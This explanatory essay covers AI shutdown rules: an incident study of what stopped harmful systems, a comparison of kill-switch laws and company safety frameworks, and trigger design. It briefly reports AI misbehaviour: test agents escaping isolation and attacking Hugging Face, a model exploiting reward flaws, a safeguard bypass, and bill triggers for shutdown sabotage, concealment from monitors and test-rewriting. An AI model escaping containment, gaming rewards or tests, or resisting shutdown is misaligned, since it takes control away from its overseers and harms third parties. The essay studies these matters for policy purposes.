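None of the proposals for pacing AI development is binding yet, and few laws specify when a running AI system must stop. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), by a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, reports that nothing stopped the system in about 80% of the incidents it studied involving harmful AI systems. Only seven of the forty laws, standards and company policies it reviewed contain a binding requirement to stop, and none of the seven uses a ratio as its trigger.

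### What stopped 1,213 harmful systems

The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, catalogues reported harms and near harms from AI. Perez used 80 of the 1,480 incidents in its May 2026 snapshot to develop a set of questions. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex then answered these questions for the remaining 1,400 without seeing each other's answers. The first question was whether AI was central to the harm, and Perez removed the 187 incidents where it was not. The other questions were what, if anything, stopped the system and whether stopping it would have been feasible. Perez fixed the rules for resolving disagreements after previewing 200 incidents but before resolving the whole set.

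| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 | 80.1% |
| A private decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 | 6.3% |
| An order from an agency or government | 58 | 4.8% |
| A court order | 41 | 3.4% |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 | 2.8% |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 | 2.6% |

Technical cut-offs, the only mechanism here that resembles a monitor with a threshold, account for just 13% of the 241 stops.

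Perez found no incident in which a stop was impossible in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents where no stop was used, one was available. In the other 632, one could have been made available, but legal authority was missing in 506 and technology in 126. For AI agents, however, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. A law that authorises officials to shut down an agent may therefore achieve little unless it also requires companies to build the means to do so.

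The 80% figure may be too high because its denominator comes from a database of things that went wrong, and a stop that prevents harm seldom makes the news. If 1,000 such cases were missing, the true share without a stop would be 44%. The definition of a stop is also hard to apply. Perez excludes a shopping mall's decision to dock its security robots days after one hit a child, because a withdrawal after a completed harm isn't supposed to count, but includes Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian.

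The two models agreed on what stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but two coders answering at random in the table's proportions would agree about 65% of the time. The models agreed on feasibility in only 60% of incidents. Resolving the contested cases the other way would raise the share of incidents without a stop to 86%, so these disagreements don't undermine the main finding. Mistakes that both models made might undermine it. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed five.

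The finding about legal authority is weaker. Perez coded harms from deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps by convention, although reliably screening such content isn't technically feasible either. Informational harms alone account for 236 of the 506 legal cases, and moving 190 cases from the legal column to the technical column would make the two columns equal.

### Seven binding requirements out of forty

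The seven are the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean framework acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Only the EU Act, the older Korean act and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping a system in operation. The other four provide for action against a service or a licence. California's law, for example, requires a provider to revoke a licence within 96 hours if the licensee has modified the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated.

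Perez leaves out laws on older activities that now use AI, such as driving, so the count excludes the power California used against Cruise. The survey also isn't exhaustive, and several of the laws it covers are not yet in force.

Perez also excludes measures that stop the service for only one user, which contain most of the numerical triggers. A Chinese technical document on generative AI requires a provider to suspend a user who enters unlawful material three times in a row or five times in a day. California's PAUSE Act, which did not become law, contained a complete halt rule for a single conversation. If a user of a companion chatbot made a second credible expression of crisis within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop talking until a human moderator had reviewed the case and decided what to do.

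### The wording of the triggers

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings them to a halt in a safe state. A human overseer controls the button, and the Act sets no numerical threshold at which that person must press it. A company using such a system must suspend its use if there is reason to think the system may present a risk. National authorities can act against a system that complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act's clearest trigger is a persistent formal fault, such as a missing conformity mark, which requires authorities to restrict, prohibit or recall the system.

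The *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after a "covered incident". Covered incidents are loss of control, sabotage of a shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitor, and unintended conduct that kills "not fewer than 10 individuals" or does at least $100 million of economic damage. The bill covers only systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and are run by companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them.

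California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on September 18 that asked experts to consider a shutoff but did not require one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, notes that the order revived parts of a bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required developers to state in advance the conditions for a full shutdown. Five days after the order, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) named four advisers.

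The resulting recommendations came out on November 18, and the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises them. The state would set baseline standards, could order an immediate shutdown "in an emergency", and could cap recursive self-improvement. The summary gives no numerical threshold for an emergency and no value for the cap. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

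| Rule | Trigger | Kind of trigger | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, stop button | Left to the human overseer | Judgement | Enacted, applies in stages |
| EU AI Act, suspension by the user company | Reason to think the system may present a risk | Judgement | Enacted, applies in stages |
| Korea, emergency shutdown | Imminent harm to life or body | Judgement | In force |
| Vietnam, suspension or recall | A serious incident | Harmful event, which someone must classify | In force since March 2026 |
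| AI Kill Switch Act, first ground | 10 deaths or $100 million of damage | Count of harm done | Bill in committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act, other grounds | Sabotage, concealment or loss of control | Event, which someone must classify | Bill in committee |
| California, September order | None | – | In effect, but creates no shutdown power |
| California, November recommendations | An emergency | Judgement | Recommendations only |

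No trigger in the table is a ratio. The thresholds in company policies for a twofold or fivefold acceleration are ratios, but they measure the pace of progress, not harm.

### Waiting for ten deaths

A rule that halts an AI system only after a set number of harms allows at least that many harms before the halt. Suppose a fault in a system that advises on medicine doses kills one person a week. The tenth death would come after ten weeks on average. The bill then gives the company up to 15 days from becoming aware of the incident to report it, so an order might not come for 12 weeks.

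A rule based on the rate of deaths could give much earlier warning. If deaths of this kind normally occurred once a year, three or more in a given three-week period would happen by chance only about once in 30,000 such periods. The rule could therefore halt the system around the third death.

The count can also cause a false halt because it has no denominator. An assistant whose mistakes killed one patient in ten million consultations would reach ten deaths after 100 million consultations, even if doctors' mistakes killed far more patients per consultation. The bill doesn't set a period for counting deaths or specify whether deaths from separate conversations are added together. Someone would also have to establish that the AI system caused the deaths.

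Sabotage, concealment and loss of control don't require any deaths, so these grounds could justify a much earlier order. But the definition of loss of control is very broad and includes pursuing any goal that the developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that covers a coding agent that rewrites a test to pass it instead of fixing the bug. On every ground, the Secretary must determine that an incident "has occurred". Evidence of a credible risk is relevant only to the rules on what shutdown capabilities a company must maintain.

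The bill also excludes anything that happens in structured testing from its covered incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Whether the exclusion would apply here depends on whether the actions of agents that have escaped a test still count as part of the test.

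California's current reporting law, reproduced by Counsel Stack, also allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident after its discovery, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law gives no one the power to stop the model in the meantime.

A halt that depends on judgement can come immediately or be delayed indefinitely. The US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second fatal crash, before anyone had established the cause, but it acted two days after China's regulator and one day after Europe's.

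### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

The fastest halt of a leading AI model so far had no published threshold. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to a few organisations that defend against cyberattacks or run infrastructure. On June 12, the US Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that suspended access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

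According to Perez, the government cited a demonstrated method of bypassing the safeguards but disclosed no specific national security finding. It never published the directive or stated its legal basis. Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that no one had shown any harm. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

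The government restored access in stages after Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the demonstrated method, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, after 19 days. This restart condition was testable, while most of the laws in Perez's survey don't offer one that is. It was also narrow, because blocking one method doesn't show that others will fail. A government worried about bypasses in general would want to know what fraction of new attempts succeed. A published limit on that ratio would have given the government and Anthropic a definite standard to debate.

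A published limit might not have prevented the halt. A single bypass may be enough to cause a disaster if it reliably unlocks the most dangerous abilities, however low the average success rate is. But without a stated criterion, neither Anthropic nor its competitors could tell which flaw would trigger the next directive. Users also lost access regardless of the risk they posed, because Anthropic couldn't stop the model for only some of them.

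### How rarely companies state a limit

Company policies could fill the gaps in the law, but most are vague about when to stop. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. A company that adopted the best practices among the 12 would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the shortfall with methods that are already known.

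Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, meaning the probability and severity of harm it will accept. The thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most policies also used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including a pause in development, and left it unclear who makes the final decision.

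Stelling and colleagues recommend paired thresholds as a model. If a measure of risk reaches a set value, a measure of the safeguards' effectiveness must reach another. If it can't, the company pauses. The researchers accept that vagueness may be pragmatic while the science is uncertain. The scores are based on companies' written commitments in 2025, not on what the companies do, and some of the policies have changed since.

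The current versions still focus on development and release. Perez found that none of the policies from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft requires the company to build the ability to interrupt a running model. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August 2026, it paused only the internal work that did not meet stronger security controls, and development continued.

Companies sometimes stop work without a numerical trigger. Anthropic rolled back some of the training of Mythos Preview in February 2026 after finding that the model was exploiting flaws in its rewards, and it froze its production reinforcement learning environments in April. It did not disclose either step until August. Outsiders can't tell how many similar problems occurred without a stop.

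### Fixed triggers and discretion

The main argument for a fixed trigger is that people who can choose whether to stop a system often don't stop it. In Perez's data, people did not use an available stop in 340 incidents, though the data don't show how many of those decisions were unreasonable. Perez also describes how a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator at a Boston-area station in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. A company has a much stronger reason to hesitate than those riders did, because halting its most profitable model would reduce its revenue.

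Fixed triggers also let outsiders check whether a company kept its promise and see when the rule is weakened. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that an emergency power is of little use if nobody knows what evidence activates it or has tested the shutdown. The article noted on November 23 that neither California's proposal nor the federal ones had become law.

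One argument for giving officials discretion is that incidents vary. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, point out that blocking an account or an internet address may be enough to stop a malicious user, while stopping an agent that has escaped its developer's control may require several companies to act together. Broader stops cause more collateral damage, so officials need to find the least disruptive one that works. A fixed trigger doesn't allow for that choice, and it can't be written for a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

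Stopping can also cause economic harm or put people in danger. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order, faulting the government for assuming that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. By one estimate, the Gulf Coast lost roughly 60,000 jobs. In 2013, firefighters in Quebec shut down the locomotive that supplied a parked oil train's air brakes. As a result, the train rolled away and killed 47 people in Lac-Mégantic. An AI system that controls a power grid or a hospital's equipment would need a tested fallback before anyone connected it to an automatic halt.

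A law can use fixed thresholds for some decisions and leave others to officials' judgement. The AI Kill Switch Act sets fixed conditions for when the Secretary's power begins, then lets the Secretary choose the action, which must be proportionate. A company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The fixed conditions make the power harder to abuse, but they also prevent early action on a credible risk. For severe harms, the reverse arrangement would probably work better. Officials could impose a short, narrow halt on their own judgement, and a fixed threshold, set well below ten deaths, would require them either to act or to publish their reasons for not acting. The bill would also need a restart condition, since it doesn't specify when an order ends.
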